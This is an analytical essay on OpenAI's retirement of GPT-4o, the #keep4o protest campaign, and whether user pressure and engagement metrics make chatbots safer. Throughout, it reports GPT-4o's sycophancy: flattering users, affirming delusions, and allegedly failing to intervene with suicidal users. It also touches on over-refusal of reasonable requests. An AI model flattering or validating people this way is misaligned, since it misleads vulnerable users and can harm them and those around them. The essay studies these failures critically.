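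The notice probably helped less. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, and people on Reddit called the two weeks a "gut-punch", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for most models. The date also offended some users because OpenAI was removing the model the day before Valentine's Day, and some considered themselves in a relationship with it.

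The effect of the lawsuits is harder to judge. The judge heard the request to combine the cases on 30 January, a day after OpenAI announced the retirement, so the ruling cannot have prompted the decision. But the cases were already under way, and keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT longer could have led to more. Retiring the model did not end the allegations. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, two months after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot drew him into dark philosophical conversations and failed to intervene when he asked whether he should kill himself. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, but they did so in October, too late to have influenced the decision.

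OpenAI could test some of these explanations. When it next retires a model, it could give randomly chosen users two weeks' notice and others three months, then compare how many complained or cancelled. It could also publish how many subscribers chose GPT-4o before and after it moved the model to a submenu. A sharp fall after the move would suggest that inconvenience drove people away, while a slow decline as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out would suggest that they preferred the newer models.

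Outsiders could run a blind test in which people compare GPT-4o with a newer model set to be friendly, but they can no longer obtain the version of GPT-4o that most protesters wanted. Wu notes that the latest fixed version in the API dates from November 2024, and OpenAI updated the ChatGPT version after that. No experiment can show how much the lawsuits mattered, but internal documents might if the plaintiffs obtain them and a court makes them public.

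### The campaign after the retirement

Users began protesting before GPT-4o was retired. When Altman appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, the host said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. Altman did not mention the retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Some users planned street protests in San Francisco and other cities. Others tried to train a substitute at home, using the API and GPT-4o's answers.

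The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued on 10 February, called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". A Chinese translation from #keep4o 社群 (2026) lists three demands: that OpenAI restore the old models in ChatGPT, release their text-only weights, and publish a signed apology for misleading users about the models' future, for switching models without notice or consent, and for its employees' mockery of vulnerable people. The complaint about notice is only partly fair. OpenAI had announced the routing in early September, though subscribers who missed the announcement would have had no warning.

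A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Few people seem to have supported the demand for GPT-4o's weights at first. The petition of 2 February asking OpenAI to release them for non-commercial research had only 472 signatures by 11 October. An older petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930, according to QbitAI. It dates from April 2025, months before OpenAI first removed the model.

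On 28 February just over 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. They brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. In May supporters marked the second anniversary of the model's release with a video billboard in Times Square, TechRadar reported.

In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version under a licence that would let anyone use and modify them. The coalition argued that this would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. That argument is weak for the March version, because the report came out seven months earlier and those ratings don't cover the harms that families allege, such as encouraging delusions or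 suicide. The March version was also probably GG, which Altman had called too sycophantic.

A campaigner who posts as BlueBeba made a narrower proposal in October. OpenAI would publish only the finished weights, keep its training data and methods secret, and no longer have to pay to run the model. BlueBeba pointed out that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too outdated to offer but too valuable to release.

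A company can stop offering a model because few people use it and still not want competitors to study it, so OpenAI's position isn't necessarily contradictory. Releasing the weights would also be irreversible. OpenAI could no longer withdraw a version that turned out to be harmful, as it withdrew HH, or route a person in crisis to another model. Supporters want the weights released largely because OpenAI would lose that control.

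### What remains of GPT-4o in December 2026

Developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024. OpenAI will shut both down on 14 January 2027. It had scheduled the original May 2024 version to end on 23 October 2026, but its later list of upcoming shutdowns omits it. Some separate speech and transcription models with GPT-4o in their names will last slightly longer.

OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, giving developers three months' notice. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The original GPT-5, which was supposed to replace GPT-4o, received the full six months and will leave the API on 11 December, about a month before GPT-4o.

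OpenAI has also removed newer models from ChatGPT soon after releasing them. It removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release and less than a month after retiring GPT-4o. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 because its personality resembled GPT-4o's soon had to switch again.

The July coalition asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights if it would not release them. OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners by 11 October, according to QbitAI.

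Anthropic made a similar promise in November 2025. It said it would preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly or used extensively in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it also records an interview with the model about its development and its preferences for future models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and later gave it a blog because its interview answers had expressed a wish to keep writing.

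Storing a model's weights should cost far less than serving the model to millions of people, and it lets the company bring the model back later. But Anthropic's promise to preserve weights doesn't guarantee access to the models, so the same promise from OpenAI would have protected GPT-4o from deletion without keeping it in ChatGPT.

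## Did the protests cost OpenAI anything, and does such pressure make AI safer?

ChatGPT kept growing through both protests, and no public figures show that many people left because of them. But the loss of a few hundred thousand subscribers would hardly show in totals as large as ChatGPT's, and Americans did use the app less after the summer of 2025. The clearest burden on OpenAI came from its own concessions, since it ran GPT-4o for another six months and raised subscribers' limits when its computing capacity was already tight. The effect on safety was mixed. In April, complaints helped remove an excessively flattering update, but in August they brought back a model that was worse than its replacement at recognising people in crisis.

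### Did users leave?

The protests produced plenty of what Hirschman called voice, meaning complaints. Exit, meaning customers leaving, is harder to measure because OpenAI does not publish how many people stop using ChatGPT or cancel their subscriptions. The evidence has to come from its total user numbers and from companies that estimate app use and spending.

| Date | Weekly users | What else was happening |
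|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI's new image generator was going viral |
| Early August 2025 | 700 million | GPT-5 was about to replace GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Google's chatbot, Gemini, was growing quickly |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | GPT-4o had left ChatGPT two weeks earlier |

The first two figures come from Turley, whom Willison (2025) quoted, and the last from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

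April is a poor test of whether dissatisfied users leave. HH was in general use for only a few days, so people had little time to quit, and new users would have masked any departures. In mid-April, Altman suggested that the user base had doubled within weeks, according to Fortune (2025). That looks exaggerated against Turley's figures, but growth was certainly fast.

In August some subscribers announced that they had cancelled, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Nobody has published a count, and some of them may have resubscribed when GPT-4o came back that weekend.

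Engagement with ChatGPT's phone app weakened that autumn. *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* (2025) reports estimates from the app-tracking company Apptopia. Between July and mid-October, the time an average American daily user spent in the app fell by 22.5%, and the number of times they opened it fell by 20.7%. Apptopia's own analysis, Grant's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*, adds that the number of daily users worldwide stopped growing in early September. People aged 17 to 25 spent more time in the app than any other age group in July, but the least by October.

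Weekly users could still rise during those months if many new users opened ChatGPT only once or twice a week. OpenAI's total also includes website users, whom Apptopia's app figures would miss.

One possible cause, which the article mentions, is that GPT-5 was less personable. If a curt chatbot had been cutting conversations short, each visit should have become shorter, but Apptopia's two percentages imply that the average visit shrank by only about 2% (0.775 ÷ 0.793 ≈ 0.98). People were mainly coming back less often. They may have liked GPT-5 less, but Apptopia suggests that the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off. Gemini's surge in September probably contributed later, but the decline had already begun.

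Apptopia also found that fewer Americans were abandoning the app altogether. A mass departure over GPT-5 should have had the opposite effect.

ChatGPT was growing strongly when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026. Altman told employees that month that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, The Decoder reported. OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. These figures don't measure cancellations, which could also have been at a record high.

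ChatGPT's growth slowed. At 10% growth a month, it would have passed a billion users in early April, but OpenAI did not announce that milestone until 31 July. CTV News attributes the delay to competition and does not mention GPT-4o.

A different controversy shows how visible it can be when users quit a product. On 27 February Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers after the news.

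The next day, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower data in The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. One-star reviews rose 775%. Downloads fell 13% that day and 5% the next, eWeek reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

There are no reports of a similar jump two weeks earlier, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some of its users may have left without causing one, since they were a small group and could cancel a subscription without deleting the app. But many Keep4o users believed that no other model could replace GPT-4o, whereas people who objected to the Pentagon deal could move to Claude and be satisfied.

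### How large a loss could the totals hide?

YipitData, which analyses a panel of people's emailed receipts, followed 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not for Claude at the end of 2025. It reported that 80.4% were still paying six months later, an average loss of about 3.6% of the remaining subscribers each month. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so at that rate about 1.8 million would leave in an ordinary month. If another 200,000 had left over GPT-4o, that month's cancellations would have risen by only 11%, and new subscribers could easily have made up the difference.

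People who already paid for an alternative were more likely to leave ChatGPT. Among 2,439 people who subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude in December, 72.5% still subscribed to ChatGPT in June. About a quarter had kept only Claude, while 5% had kept only ChatGPT. The receipts do not record why people cancelled, and the period includes both GPT-4o's retirement and the Pentagon deal.

The money at stake was also modest for OpenAI. A Plus subscription costs $240 a year, so 100,000 cancellations would cost the company $24 million a year. That is about a quarter of 1% of the nearly $10 billion that OpenAI expected from ChatGPT in 2025, according to Fortune (December 2025).

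TBPN Digest's *GPT-4o's companion users may have saved it from retirement* (2025) puts the risk much higher. It estimates that a million people, worth about $200 million a year, relied on GPT-4o mainly for companionship, and infers from the speed of the August reversal that 5–10% of subscribers might have cancelled. This is speculation, and a million people would have been only about 3% of the roughly 35 million subscribers OpenAI had in July 2025, a figure from The Information cited in Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026). OpenAI may also have reversed quickly because it was easy to restore a model it already had.

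OpenAI could estimate how many subscribers it lost over GPT-4o's retirement by comparing cancellation rates between subscribers who often chose the model and similar subscribers who did not. Outsiders know only that any loss was too small to stop ChatGPT's growth.

### What OpenAI wanted more of

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers asked why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and HH had done well on that measure in its A/B test.

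OpenAI had already seen with GPT-4o how much a model's manner could raise these numbers. In a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, people involved in training the model said that staff credited it with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, an earlier *Journal* article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), described this training. In passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes from it, people involved in training say that the method of learning from users' choices between pairs of answers was called LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization".

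Users liked early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily in this way, even though these versions did not do noticeably better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because of the model's success.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

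OpenAI faced real competition. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025). ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia data in Nolan's *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026). ChatGPT could still have grown over that year if the market grew by more than about 53%, but the falling share would worry a company that had dominated its market.

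In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red". He told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues write that these signals include one-click feedback, and that relying on it had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that reliance and could now get the benefits.

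Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LMArena, as Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. In October, the March version of GPT-4o had ranked well above the chat version of GPT-5 on LMArena.

Users won back GPT-4o in August by complaining, but they could also alarm OpenAI by using ChatGPT less, even if nobody posted about it. In Hirschman's terms, somebody who opens ChatGPT three times a day instead of four has begun a small exit. OpenAI can count those lost visits, but it cannot tell from the count whether using ChatGPT less left the person worse off.

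### The case for trusting user pressure

Three days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI argued in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its interests coincide with its users'. The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also tracked whether they returned, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it told users, reasoning that people ChatGPT really helps will want more from it and may subscribe.

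In *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, an analyst at Constellation Research drew a related conclusion from the April episode. Customers are likely to stay because of how a model behaves, the analyst argued, since the average person will hardly notice a 1% better score in mathematics. On this view, a company has a commercial reason to fix a model that behaves badly.

The April episode is the best evidence that public pressure can make AI safer. Users noticed the flattery at once and ridiculed it, and OpenAI began a full rollback three days after it finished releasing the update, HH. A regulator would have struggled to act so quickly. The embarrassment also led OpenAI to build a sycophancy test and later to use a sycophancy score in training GPT-5 to make it less sycophantic. By every available measurement, GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o did.

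However, OpenAI fixed only as much as people complained about. It went back to GG, which was also sycophantic, but most of the public pressure disappeared once ChatGPT stopped praising ridiculous business ideas. Adler, a former employee, and others kept asking whether the model was really fixed, but their questions put less pressure on OpenAI than thousands of jokes had.

OpenAI's claim about aligned goals also depends on why people return to ChatGPT. They might return because it fixed their spreadsheet, or because it agrees, when nobody else does, that their family is plotting against them. Both count as signs of usefulness under the company's measure.

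### The case against it

Critics of OpenAI think what users want is part of the problem. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, published after OpenAI restored the model in August, quotes a writer who argued that "humans want self-destructive things" and that companies like OpenAI have strong incentives to supply them. Georgetown Law had said more mildly that AI companies have an incentive to create products users enjoy.

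Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Platformer argues that OpenAI made its models less sycophantic after people were harmed, lost engagement as a result, and then spent much of late 2025 looking for ways to win it back. It thinks growth was increasingly winning arguments inside the company. (Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.)

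The events of August seem to confirm this. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a model that was less sycophantic and better at recognising a crisis, but under pressure it restored GPT-4o within days. In later question-and-answer sessions, users again pushed for fewer restrictions. Platformer writes that they seemed more upset about refusals of reasonable requests than about safety. In November, according to The Decoder, many paying users told OpenAI that its policies were patronising.

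But the argument holds only if users were demanding validation and OpenAI gave it to them, and both are only partly true. Many of the August protesters wanted a say in which model they used, or wanted to keep a tool they relied on at work. In experiments, people show a fairly modest preference for flattery, and many choose a chatbot that challenges them.

OpenAI gave way only in part. It restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so if they made up roughly 35 million of its 700 million weekly users, about 95% could not go back to the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer with what it called "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Six months later it retired GPT-4o despite another protest, although by then it also faced lawsuits that gave it a reason to resist.

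There is also no good evidence that Code Orange or the code red made ChatGPT less safe. Platformer notes that GPT-5.2, released in December, responded better to messages about suicide, self-harm and mental health while wrongly refusing fewer requests, according to OpenAI's safety report. That is OpenAI's own assessment and does not cover everything critics fear, but it suggests that a company under pressure to win users can sometimes improve safety and popularity together.

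### Were the people who complained the people at risk?

Such pressure mostly does not make AI safer. The people who mocked HH, the GPT-4o update released in April, recognized its flattery and were in little danger from it, while users who believed the flattery had no reason to complain.

The users who mocked HH still helped the others. HH was sycophantic towards almost everyone, so people who could recognise the sycophancy exposed it for those who could not. This works only if a model treats both groups alike. If a model learned to flatter only the people who responded well to it, sceptics would have nothing to screenshot. OpenAI's memory feature could in principle help a model tell the two groups apart.

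The people who complained in August valued GPT-4o and could see exactly what they had lost, but it was harder for them to see what they might gain from a model that pushed back. Suppose GPT-4o would have encouraged the man with the board-game business to take out his loan, and GPT-5 would have talked him out of it. He would remember GPT-5 as the chatbot that spoiled his plan and would never find out what the loan would have cost him, so he probably wouldn't post in GPT-5's favor.

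Some of the people at risk were not users. Platformer reports that the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI in December 2025. The son, who died by suicide after killing her, had held a series of delusional conversations with ChatGPT. His own son told the *Wall Street Journal* that his father had been isolated and talked only to an AI that "affirmed every thought he had". Whatever a court decides about the cause, the woman could not have protected herself by clicking thumbs-down or cancelling a subscription.

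Families such as hers eventually put pressure on OpenAI through the courts. Lawsuits are much slower than a hashtag campaign and usually begin after the harm has happened, but they at least come from people who know what the harm was.

### Did OpenAI's measurements record the harm?

In April 2025, users' ratings and use of ChatGPT were not a reliable guide to its safety. According to OpenAI, the A/B test covered only ratings and patterns of use, so some harm would have looked like success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for hours every day, with devastating results.

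Suppose that 1,000 people in a test use ChatGPT three days a week, and a new version draws ten of them into conversations so absorbing that they return every day. The average rises from 3 days to 3.04. The team sees a slight improvement in its main measure but can't tell from it that ten people may be in trouble.

Measuring distress directly would help, but rare harms are hard to detect in a small trial. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that share by a tenth, to 0.077%, another 49,000 people among 700 million users would show such signs in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million people in each half of an A/B test, even if its software recognised every case correctly. If the update doubled the share, about 34,000 in each half would be enough.

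So a well-designed trial could have caught a very dangerous update but might easily have missed a slightly dangerous one. Counting only people with obvious signs of psychosis or mania may also understate the risk. Mental-health professionals told the *Times* that chatbots' constant validation was most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5–15% of the population.

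OpenAI has improved its measurements since then. It now searches conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents if their child describes plans to hurt themselves. Only OpenAI knows whether these measurements can outweigh a fall in daily users when someone has to approve a new model.

### Would more choice and better measurement help?

One reply to the critics is that OpenAI need not choose a single personality for hundreds of millions of people. Ticong reports that in August Altman promised tools that would let users add warmth, remove emojis or ask for cold logic. After the GPT-5 launch, Platformer argued that AI companies should give users control where they can, and otherwise at least tell them which model is answering.

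Letting users choose ChatGPT's tone reduces the pressure to make it more flattering for everyone to satisfy those who miss GPT-4o. This helps less if a warmer setting also makes the model more likely to agree with users, since the people who choose it may include those who most need to hear disagreement. Futurism complained that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's message differs from sycophancy. The difference is that "Good question" does little harm if the question is good and the answer is honest. OpenAI could let users adjust how often ChatGPT offers such praise, while holding every setting to the same standard of candour and publishing sycophancy scores for each one.

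Another possible remedy is to measure satisfaction better. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Return rates cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but they measure only whether someone came back. OpenAI could instead give a new model to randomly chosen users, wait three months, and ask everyone in the trial whether they regretted acting on its advice and how they were sleeping, spending money and getting on with their families. The survey would need to include people who had stopped using ChatGPT, because those who stay are more likely to be happy with it.

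Such a survey would catch many ordinary regrets, such as taking a bad loan. It would be less likely to catch someone who still believed after three months that he had discovered a world-changing formula, and the people in the worst trouble might not reply at all. It would also be slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1, so the company might already have replaced the model being tested by the time the results came in.

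Some people don't think OpenAI should protect them from a chatbot they like. OpenAI's staff had this argument long before GPT-4o. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Krueger and others at OpenAI thought letting Replika use the technology was risky, but some colleagues replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

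In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend, and adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. The company left the question of how erotica might affect users' well-being to a council of outside experts.

The argument that adults should choose for themselves is strong for someone who knows what they are getting. OpenAI has no good reason to overrule a woman who enjoys an affectionate chatbot every evening, sees her friends and takes her medical questions to a doctor. The argument is weaker for teenagers, for people whose illness affects their judgement, and when the harm falls on somebody else. It also depends on customers being able to tell a warm companion from one that agrees with whatever they say, which many participants in experiments could not do. To make an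 informed choice, customers would need OpenAI to tell them how each personality affects the advice they get as well as how it sounds.
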